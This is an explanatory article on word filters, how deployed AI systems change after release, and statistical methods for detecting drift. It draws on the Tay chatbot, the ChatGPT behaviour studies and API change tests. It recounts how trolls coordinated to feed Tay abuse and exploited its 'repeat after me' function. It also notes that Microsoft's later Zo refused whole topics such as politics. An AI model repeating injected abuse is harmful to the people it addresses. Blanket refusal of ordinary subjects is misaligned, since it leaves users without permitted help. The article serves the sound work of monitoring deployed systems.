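# Word filters and the monitoring of what AI systems learn after release

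## What a word filter does and how a released system keeps learning

A word filter is a rule that blocks, masks or replaces text containing any word or phrase on a list, called a blocklist. Companies use word filters to keep profanity, slurs or a competitor's name out of what their chatbots and coding assistants write. The software compares only strings of characters, not their meaning, so a word filter takes little computing power and is easy to explain, but a misspelling can defeat it.

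An AI system can change after release, for instance because the company retrains it on users' reactions. Engineers who monitor a system compare its current behavior with its earlier behavior and look for unintended changes. The best-known failure is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. A word filter could have hidden some of what Tay had picked up from the public, but it would not have removed any of it.

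### Tokens, weights and the four places for a filter

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word; OpenAI puts the average for English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* gives the examples of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four (fl, ug, el, horn). Capitals and spaces also change the token, so "world" in the middle of a sentence is token number 1917, while "World" at the start of one is number 10343. Because the same word can correspond to different tokens, it is harder to ban a word token by token.

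A model's weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training, determine how likely each token is. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses at the next word are largely random. After the model has processed a great deal of text, "right", "around" and "back" become likely. OpenAI adds that the model keeps no copies of its training text, which is broadly right but too strong if taken literally. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) cites research that recovered memorised text from language models. A habit of using some word is normally spread across the weights, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting a line from a file.

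A word filter can act on what users type, the data a model learns from, the tokens the model is about to produce, or the finished text.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a word filter as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of controls for companies that build on language models. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can list up to 10,000 items of no more than three words each, and can turn on a profanity list that AWS keeps up to date. When a user's message or the model's finished reply contains an exact match, the guardrail blocks it and shows a message that the customer wrote in advance. The customer can also set the guardrail to report the match and let the text through. Input and output have separate settings, so a shop could let users type a rival's name but stop its assistant from writing it. Exact matching suits brand names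 and swear words but not anything that depends on context, for which AWS offers other controls, such as a filter for whole topics.

Developers filter training data much earlier, before the model learns from it. OpenAI removes hate speech, adult content and spam from the internet text it trains on, though it does not explain how its filters recognise them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clearer example of word filtering at this stage. Some of its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI responded in part by filtering out training data that contained the names of such creatures.

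A filter can also work while the model is writing. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it uses those scores to pick the next token. The filter lowers the scores of banned tokens so far that the software never picks them. vLLM, a program for running language models, has a function that does this for a list of bad words given as token numbers. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Exclude words from GPT-2 generate( )*, a user who wanted to keep certain words out of the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was likewise told to look up each word's token numbers and pass them as a list. The recommended lookup puts a space before the word, so it finds the form that occurs in the middle of a sentence, and a capitalised form needs its own entry.

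### How a released system changes

Predicting the next word is only part of training. Developers also use a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a small worked example. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Suppose training assigns 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

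0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero only when *p* is more than 25%. A model trained to raise its average reward will therefore suggest an edit when acceptance is at least that likely and otherwise show nothing. Nobody writes this rule into the model; it follows from three numbers. A careless choice of numbers would produce a bad rule just as reliably. (Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.)

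A round of training ends with a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that engineers can test, release or restore. Many deployed models then stay unchanged until the company releases the next checkpoint. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe how this affects agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. An agent that works out a difficult customer request today has to work it out again when the same request arrives tomorrow. The three work for a company that sells memory for agents, so they have a reason to stress the point. But Jain, whose company does retrain on usage data, similarly reports that as of 2025 most other providers released a new model only every few months.

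A chat assistant can refer to something the user typed ten minutes earlier because the software sends the earlier messages back to the model along with each new one. The assistant has not learned them in any lasting sense, and they are gone in a new conversation unless the company has built a way to carry them over.

Companies have good reasons to leave a released model's weights unchanged. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing them is losing the model's certification, followed by the computing time. Benchmark reports, integration tests, outside sign-offs and red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) all apply to one specific set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once its weights change.

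Still, a released system can change by three routes.

The company can retrain the model's weights on data from its use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this for its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a checkpoint, turns users' responses to it into reward signals and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good, repeating the cycle as often as every five hours. OpenAI also improves ChatGPT by training it on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business customers' data by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A company can also leave the model's own weights unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) did this with a small model, training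 the adapter each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The judge was either the model itself or a separate program that read the user's reaction.

A system with persistent memory can also change while its weights stay the same, by storing notes and reading them later. In a system tested by Tablan and colleagues, an agent finishes a task, receives a verdict on it, and writes a short rule in ordinary language to an external store, which it can search during later tasks. Some consumer products work similarly. Anthropic explains that its assistant Claude saves notes without being asked, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts from the new date. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes how users can view these notes by topic and edit or delete them. Abbas and colleagues consider the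 main advantage of memory over retraining to be that an operator can correct or delete a stored item without changing the weights.

The remaining route is from one model to its successor. Developers often use a model's outputs as training examples, so any habits in those outputs are passed on too. The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models spread partly this way. A reward signal favoured answers with creature words, some of those answers became training examples, and the model became even more likely to use the words. The examples came from OpenAI's own training runs, so no user had to teach the model anything. Opting out of training on one's conversations prevents retraining on them but doesn't block this route. OpenAI's Temporary Chat keeps a conversation out of both training and memory.

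### Blocking a word is not the same as preventing the learning

Suppose an online shop retrains its support assistant every week on the chats that customers rated highly. Customers are amused when the assistant calls the delivery firm "the snails" and rate those chats well, so after a few weeks the assistant uses the nickname widely. The shop puts "snails" on a blocklist for finished replies, and customers no longer see the word.

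The filter does not change the weights, so the assistant is as likely to produce the nickname as before. It keeps drafting replies that the filter has to block, or it writes "slugs", which is not on the filter's list. The weekly retraining also still favours jokes about the delivery firm. To stop the learning, the shop has to act earlier, by removing those chats from the training data or changing the score so that the joke no longer raises it. If the nickname had come from a stored note, deleting the note might be enough.

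The filter can also make the habit harder to notice. If the shop counts the nickname only in what customers see, the count drops to zero and the problem looks solved. The shop can track whether the habit is growing by counting blocklist matches before blocking them.

Developers of coding assistants have faced this choice. Jain cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, scored each possible suggestion with a small separate model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Like a word filter, this held back outputs without making the main model less likely to produce them. Cursor instead retrained its main model to make fewer bad suggestions, and reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jain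 does not compare retraining with filtering on the same model, so it is unclear whether a filter would have done as well.

### Precision, recall and drift

Recall and precision measure how well a filter or an alarm works. Recall is the share of unwanted texts that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually unwanted. The two can differ widely, and they usually do when unwanted texts are rare.

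A hypothetical service sends 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 1,000 are unwanted. Its filter catches 60% of the unwanted replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted replies | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable replies | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All replies | 5,595 | 994,405 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 60%. Precision is 600 out of 5,595, or about 11%, so roughly nine flags in ten are false alarms. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the 0.5% error rate applies to 999,000 replies, while the 60% recall applies to only 1,000. At one minute per flag, a person would need 93 hours to check the day's flags.

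Overall accuracy is no help here. The filter treats 99.46% of replies correctly, and a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

In general, if *b* is the share of texts that are unwanted, *r* the recall and *f* the share of acceptable texts wrongly flagged, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Raising recall in the example to 100% lifts precision only to about 17%. Cutting the false flag rate from 0.5% to 0.05% instead lifts it to about 55%. But the obvious way to cut a word filter's false flags is to drop ambiguous words from the blocklist, and some unwanted replies that contain those words will then get through.

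Precision also applies to what a system learns from. Kongsilp uses the term for the share of accepted attempts that actually succeeded. Accepting a failed attempt does more lasting damage than wrongly blocking a reply, because the system then trains on the failure.

Precision can also change when nobody has touched the filter. If unwanted replies become ten times as common, at 10,000 a day, the precision of the filter in the example rises from 11% to about 55%. This is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or error rate. Users may also start asking about a new product, for example, or a word may appear in replies more often than it did last month.

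Abbas and colleagues propose a way to measure drift between two versions of a system. Engineers put the same test requests to both and record whether the system answers, declines, passes the case to a person or authorises an action. Drift is the share of requests for which the outcome differs, so if 20 out of 1,000 differ, drift is 2%. The new version may be handling those 20 better, but the engineers know which requests to check. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the measure's main weakness, which is that it misses changes in what an answer says when both versions answer. They recommend also scoring the answers for correctness. Even that would miss the shop assistant's nickname, because a reply about "the snails" can give the right delivery date. To find it, someone has to count the word each week and decide when a rise is too large to be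 chance.

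## Statistical tests for change in a running system, from 2004

A weekly count goes up and down even when nothing has changed, so engineers need a statistical rule for when to raise an alarm. Some rules use the system's error rate. If a model that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 8% of the time, something may have changed. Other rules compare recent data with older data, which engineers can do without knowing which answers were right.

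### Changed inputs and changed answers

Suppose customers of an online shop start asking its assistant about deliveries abroad. The assistant's inputs have changed, but the right answer to each question hasn't. Now suppose the shop extends its returns period from 14 days to 30. Customers ask the same questions as before, but the old answer about returns is now wrong.

Statisticians write *p*(*x*) for the distribution of inputs and *p*(*y* | *x*) for the distribution of correct answers to a given input. A change in *p*(*x*) alone is covariate shift, and a change in *p*(*y* | *x*) is concept drift, although some writers use "concept drift" for both. Covariate shift does harm only if the system handles the new inputs badly. Concept drift makes previously correct answers wrong, and a test on the inputs alone can't detect it.

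### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, wrote a rule for systems that handle cases one at a time and find out soon afterwards whether each answer was right. While nothing changes, the error rate of such a system should fall or level off as it learns. A clear rise suggests that the model no longer fits. The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, has four steps:

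1. After *i* cases, compute the error rate *p* and its standard deviation *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*), which measures how far *p* typically strays by chance.
2. Whenever *p* + *s* is lower than ever before, record the current values as *p*₀ and *s*₀.
3. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*₀ + 2*s*₀, issue a warning and start saving cases.
4. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*₀ + 3*s*₀, declare drift and train a new model on the cases saved since the warning. If the error rate drops back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

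A system that makes 50 errors in its first 1,000 cases has an error rate *p* of 0.05 and an *s* of 0.0069, which puts the warning line at 0.0638 and the drift line at 0.0707. If it makes 80 errors in the next 1,000 cases, *p* over all 2,000 cases rises to 0.065 and *s* falls to 0.0055. Their sum is 0.0705, above the warning line and just under the drift line. If the errors come at an even pace, the warning arrives about 330 cases after the change and the drift signal after about 1,025.

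DDM is slow here because *p* is an average over the system's whole history. If the system had handled 10,000 cases with a 5% error rate before the change, DDM would take about 1,740 more cases to signal drift. A jump from 5% to 20% after the first 1,000 cases would trigger the signal within about 100 more. DDM also repeats its test after every case, so a system that runs for years will produce more false alarms than the paper's confidence levels (95% for a warning, 99% for drift) suggest.

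Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets. In one of them, each case is a point in a square, and the right answer depends on whether the point lies below a sine curve. After 1,000 cases the right answers are reversed but the distribution of the points stays the same, which makes this pure concept drift. A neural network without DDM ended with an error rate of 48.9%, and one with DDM ended with 1.9%. DDM made little difference on a dataset where the change was gradual, with error rates of 23.3% without it and 22.5% with it.

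Another test used real prices from the electricity market of New South Wales, where nobody knew whether or when drift had occurred. A decision tree predicted whether the price would be above or below its recent average. Trained on all the earlier data, the tree was wrong 18.7% of the time on the final day. With DDM choosing the training data, it was wrong 10.4% of the time, which matched the best result from an exhaustive search made with hindsight. DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, which should have contained no drift.

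### ADWIN's adaptive window

An engineer can avoid DDM's long memory by averaging over only recent cases, but then has to guess how many to include. A shorter window reacts faster to change but gives noisier averages. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, presented ADWIN, a program that adjusts the window's length automatically. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, the program drops the older part. Otherwise, the window keeps growing.

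In the example above, a split at the moment of change compares 5% with 8%, whereas DDM uses the combined figure of 6.5%. The gap of 3 percentage points is about 2.7 times its standard deviation, which would be fairly convincing if this one comparison had been planned in advance. But ADWIN tries many splits, and one may look unusual by luck, so it requires a larger gap. This stricter threshold let Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and misses real changes. The same procedure works for other running figures, such as the share of requests that an assistant declines.

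### Comparing two distributions

DDM needs someone to mark the answers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't, because it compares two samples of any measured quantity, such as the length of users' messages. For each length *z*, let *F*(*z*) be the share of old messages no longer than *z*, and *G*(*z*) the share of new ones. The test uses the largest gap between them:

*Z* = max |*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)|.

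If 60% of last month's messages had at most 20 words, only 45% of this month's do, and the gap is no larger at any other length, *Z* is 0.15. Whether this is statistically significant depends on the sample size. With 100 messages in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about one time in twenty, so 0.15 is unremarkable. With 1,000 in each, the threshold is about 0.06. With a million in each, it is about 0.002, and a large service will find a "significant" difference almost every time it runs the test.

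The population stability index, which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models, measures how large a shift is. The engineer sorts cases into categories and computes

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*),

where *p* is a category's old share and *q* its new one. Suppose 50% of a shop's messages were about delivery, 30% about returns and 20% about products, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Delivery contributes 0.022, returns nothing and products 0.041, so the index is about 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are minor and values above 0.25 are serious. These limits are conventions, and they ignore sample size. With only 100 messages in each period, chance alone would give an index of about 0.04 on average.

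### Testing the tests on images

These methods work on one quantity at a time, but an image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of handling this. They altered sets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, for instance by adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of one class. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all) and the number of new images given to the test.

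The researchers first condensed each image into a few numbers. The most effective way was to run the images through an existing ten-class classifier and use its ten output probabilities. They then ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each probability. Because running ten tests gives ten chances of a false alarm, they divided the usual 5% threshold by ten and raised an alarm only if at least one test's p-value fell below 0.5%.

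| Share of shifts detected | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| All shifts, classifier outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Small shifts, classifier outputs | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Large shifts, classifier outputs | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The tests detect large shifts quickly but miss small ones about half the time, even with 10,000 images, which makes it hard to catch a change early.

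Some of the alarms also came from harmless changes. In one experiment, the older sample of photographs showed objects on a turntable from one side, and the newer sample showed them from the other. The test correctly found a difference, but the classifier recognised the objects just as well. The test also raised an alarm about the official training and test sets of the digit collection. Researchers had treated the two sets as interchangeable, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

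To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from old. They obtained correct labels for the images it was most certain were new and checked the main model's answers against them. This took between 100 and 1,000 times fewer labels than checking the whole sample, but the method still needs someone who can supply the correct labels.

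### Why free text is harder

DDM requires feedback soon after each reply on whether it was right, which is a large problem for a chat assistant. Gama and colleagues noted that in some applications users give only partial feedback. Most people don't rate a chatbot's replies, and those who do may not be typical. A wrong answer about a tax deadline may be discovered only months later, if ever. Some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, have no single correct answer.

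Tests on the inputs avoid this difficulty but also flag harmless changes of topic. During a World Cup, users ask about football and the distribution of words in their messages changes sharply, but the assistant may answer as well as before. This is the turntable problem again, and it will come up far more often because people's interests change all the time.

Engineers also have to turn text into numbers or categories before they can test it. They can count single words, or describe each message by features such as its topic and length. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system of the second kind, ProxyDrift, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, ProxyDrift uses only structured descriptions of requests, not their text. It compares old and new cases with a permutation test, which mixes them,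 splits them at random many times and checks how often a random split differs as much as the real one. ProxyDrift can also generate artificial requests for testing, which an unguided language model could not reliably distinguish from human ones.

The paper reports that the descriptions carry measurable information about user satisfaction, so an alarm is at least somewhat connected to quality. But any summary can hide a change. Rabanser and colleagues note that in their own method, many different inputs have the same condensed form, so the inputs can shift while the condensed form stays the same.

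### Probe sets and the 2023 study of ChatGPT

All these methods were built to detect changes in the world around a model. With a hosted language model, the worry is often that the company has changed the model while its customers keep asking the same things. Engineers can test for this by comparing versions on the same requests, as Abbas and colleagues propose. A fixed set of such requests is called a probe set. Because the requests stay the same, differences in the answers can't come from changes in the users. *ChatLog* (2023), an early ongoing example, kept daily and monthly records of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks.

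The best-known study of this kind is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They put eight sets of tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. Some of GPT-4's results changed dramatically:

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly told prime from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
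| Answered opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that ran and passed tests as given | 52% | 10% |
| Same code after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Correct on US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Exact answers to questions needing several Wikipedia pages | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The prompt for the prime number questions asked the model to reason step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged about four and were usually just "No".

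Comparing scores alone would have missed much of the change. GPT-4's medical score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers differed between the versions, because the update had corrected some mistakes and introduced others. Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions, to estimate how much of the difference between versions was noise. The March and June versions gave different answers to 27% of the questions, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June).

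Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed many readers' conclusion that the study proved GPT-4 had become worse. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their capabilities in the long and expensive first phase of training. Companies then regularly adjust behaviour by fine-tuning, a cheaper round of extra training. Behaviour can therefore change a great deal while capability stays about the same.

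The maths test in the first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They interpreted this to mean that neither version could do the task and that the apparent collapse in accuracy was a change of default guess.

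Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and the 84.0% comes from this larger set. A model that always guessed "prime" would score only 50% on it, so the two results seem to conflict. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest. If so, the model had lost a little real skill by June, though much less than the headlines implied.

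On code, the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, so the reply as a whole would not run. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one. Zou himself told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

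None of this helps a developer whose program fed GPT-4's replies straight into a code runner. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would. In a talk that October, they named prompt sensitivity as one of the hard problems in evaluating language models, because a score may reflect the wording of the question more than the model. If the score on a probe set drops, it is therefore worth trying other wordings before concluding that the model has lost an ability.

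### Cheaper tests for hosted models, 2025 and 2026

A large probe set is expensive to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, replaced it with a single-letter prompt. They send the model an "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate a little even when the model is the same, partly because the servers process many users' requests together. So the researchers repeat the request, average each token's value before and after a suspected change, and run a permutation test on the difference.

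They tried the one-letter test on 290 altered copies of five small models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, it gave the changed model the higher score about 92% of the time, against 88% for a set of 100 algebra questions. The uncertainty ranges of those figures overlap, so the one-letter test may not be better overall, but it was clearly better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions did so only when about one in 16 was removed. At the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a year of hourly testing would cost $0.14 with the one-letter test and $332 with the algebra questions.

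Chauvin and colleagues then tested 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No company confirmed any of them. Two of the companies the researchers asked did not reply, and two others declined to give details. The count may be too low, because the test compares one day with the next and could miss a slow change over several months. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It can't show what a system has stored in persistent memory, because it sends only an "x" from outside any user's account.

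Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore used only the output tokens. They look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied for first place, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, close to zero. Suppose the top two tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.99. At a temperature of 0.01, the software picks the higher-scoring token about 73% of the time. If an update lowers that token's score by 0.02, the figure falls to 27%. At a temperature of 1, the same update would change the figure by only half a percentage point.

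Such prompts were easy to find. The researchers sent each random prompt three times and kept those that produced different tokens. When two tokens are exactly tied, this detects the tie three times in four. For most services, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests. They ran the method on 131 services and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only output tokens.

Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025, cited by Chauvin and colleagues, show why outside checks are needed. They affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak and went undetected for weeks. But a test this sensitive will also react to changes that no user would notice, and it needs a baseline for how much an unchanged model's outputs vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this by giving two unchanged models the same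 prompts 20 or 30 times, including at temperature zero.

A company still needs questions about its own product to find out whether a change matters. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies that build on hosted models treat a model update like any other software change and write "production contracts", explicit rules such as "JSON outputs must be valid" (JSON is a common data format). A rule that replies must contain only runnable code would have caught GPT-4's new formatting marks in June 2023, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

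## Chatbots that learned from the public, 2011 to 2022

In 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Around that time, IBM researcher Eric Brown fed it Urban Dictionary, a website where the public defines slang, to help it handle informal language. Watson couldn't tell polite words from profanity, and in a test one of its answers to a researcher contained the word "bullshit". It had also picked up some bad habits from Wikipedia. Brown's team of 35 then wrote a filter to stop the swearing and removed Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory. *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reported the story in Fortune magazine, and the blog Rough Type quoted the main passage.

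The headline of ABC News' *'Watson' Needed Filter for Computer Curser Problem* (2013) mentions only the filter, but removing Urban Dictionary dealt with the cause. The team could do this because it had added the dictionary itself, as a single source, and knew what to take out. The filter was still useful because a question-answering system can't give up an encyclopedia as easily as a slang dictionary.

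A bad source of language is harder to remove when it is the program's own users. In 2014 Anthony Garvan released a game called Bot or Not?, in which players chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bot reused phrases from earlier conversations. According to a Washington Post article republished by NDTV, Garvan typed "Hi!" after the game had become popular on Reddit, and the bot answered with a racial slur. A handful of players had noticed that it reused phrases and had sent it many racist messages. Garvan partly fixed the problem by removing the slurs and changing the game so it teased players who tried to put them back.

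The same article describes a simpler failure, a 2015 Coca-Cola campaign whose software turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text characters. Staff at Gawker, a news site, set up a bot that fed it passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account published several of them. The software had learned nothing and merely republished what it received. It was much harder to tell whether Tay had learned offensive material or was merely repeating it.

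### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. It followed XiaoIce, a similar chatbot in China that had about 40 million users, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and on lines written by comedians. They expected it to learn more from its conversations. Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016), published the day after the launch, quotes Microsoft's launch material: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

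At first Tay posted harmless jokes. Within hours, someone on 4chan, a message board known for trolling, shared a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Many users exploited a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever they dictated. Tay was soon posting Holocaust denial and insults that named a female game developer. Microsoft began deleting the worst posts. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020), which draws on press reports, a Washington Post journalist suspected that staff were also editing the replies, because Tay gave nearly identical answers in favour of gender equality.

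Microsoft suspended Tay's account after about 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst quoted by Ingram, thought that Microsoft should have had people check Tay's posts for the first few days, even if this slowed its replies. To check them all, Microsoft would have needed a very large staff or would have had to make Tay post much less often.

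Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) write in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes". But the two tweets they reproduce are more than 12 hours apart, so Microsoft had some time to react. An error-rate alarm would not have helped, because small talk has no correct answers. An hourly count of slurs in Tay's posts, however, would probably have shown the change well before the shutdown.

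Microsoft apologised on 25 March. Five days later, it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to its more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it offline again.

### Conflicting accounts of Tay's filters

Microsoft said in its apology that it had "implemented a lot of filtering" and stress-tested Tay under many conditions. Ingram had reported that the company apparently didn't automatically filter specific terms, even racist labels and common swear words. According to Wikipedia, the news site Ars Technica found that Tay gave safe, canned answers on certain subjects, such as Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014. Sinders (2016), who worked on chatbot software, noticed the same thing in *Microsoft’s Tay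 is an Example of Bad Design*, and pointed out that Tay had no prepared responses for rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry.

These accounts could all be true. Tay could have had canned answers for a few subjects but no word filter on its replies. Microsoft may also have filtered Tay's original training data, but that would not have filtered what users typed later. Rivas and colleagues state that Tay had no filter on what it learned, but they relied on published reports rather than inside knowledge of the system.

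Ingram's report is based on the tweets, which support it fairly well. Even a basic profanity list would have blocked Tay's tweet about hating feminists, which contained a common swear word. It would not have blocked one of the most widely quoted tweets, which claimed that George W. Bush was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that Hitler would have done a better job than the current president. Blocking that tweet would have required adding "Hitler" to the list, which would have prevented Tay from answering ordinary history questions about him. The developers of other Twitter bots who were amazed that Tay apparently had no blocklist had a point, but a blocklist would have stopped only the crudest abuse.

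In its apology, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack" that "exploited a vulnerability" and admitted to a "critical oversight", but did not say what the vulnerability was. The "repeat after me" function is the obvious candidate. As late as 2020, Wikipedia's article said it was not publicly known whether this was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned. IEEE Spectrum describes it as built in but cites no source. The apology also doesn't explain what the filters did, how Tay stored users' messages or how many of its tweets were abusive.

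### Repeating and learning

If a user dictates a slur and the bot repeats it, the system need not have changed. A bot that had lastingly learned the abuse would later produce it for other users who hadn't asked for it. In a possible example from IEEE Spectrum, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". The magazine takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, but the reply could also have come from the public data that Microsoft used before the launch. To find out, someone would have had to give Tay the same probe set at the launch and again that evening.

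Other accounts make it plausible that Tay retained what users taught it. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor write in *Let's Talk About Race* (2018) that Tay's main database kept growing as it added its conversations with users. According to Rivas and colleagues, Tay also added the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary. If so, a troll who used "repeat after me" got an offensive tweet immediately and may have caused more later.

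Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought that "learning" was the wrong word. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*, he described Tay as a statistical process that recorded strings of words, cut them up and put them back together. He listed the fixes that people had already proposed:

- a list of terms to avoid
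- a ban on learning from a single user
- a ban on using newly learned material in public
- a human moderator

He argued that all of them would make Tay seem smarter without making it smarter, because Tay did not understand what it was saying. He wanted to give it just enough knowledge to recognise when someone was playing with it. Tay could then say so, and it could name the source whenever it repeated a user's "fact" in public. He guessed that this would shame most bullies into stopping. That seems optimistic, because the attackers had organised on an anonymous message board.

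Hammond is right that Tay did not understand its tweets, but by his own description, text from one user could end up in messages to others, which is a change after release. The repair would have depended on how that change happened. If Tay merely stored phrases, Microsoft could have deleted everything from the hours of the attack, much as IBM deleted Urban Dictionary. If the conversations had altered a model's weights, Microsoft would have had to restore an earlier checkpoint.

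### Zo and the case against blocklists

In December 2016 Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, which stayed online until 2019. Zo shut down conversations about whole topics, including politics and religion. If a user kept pressing, it left with a line such as "im better than u bye".

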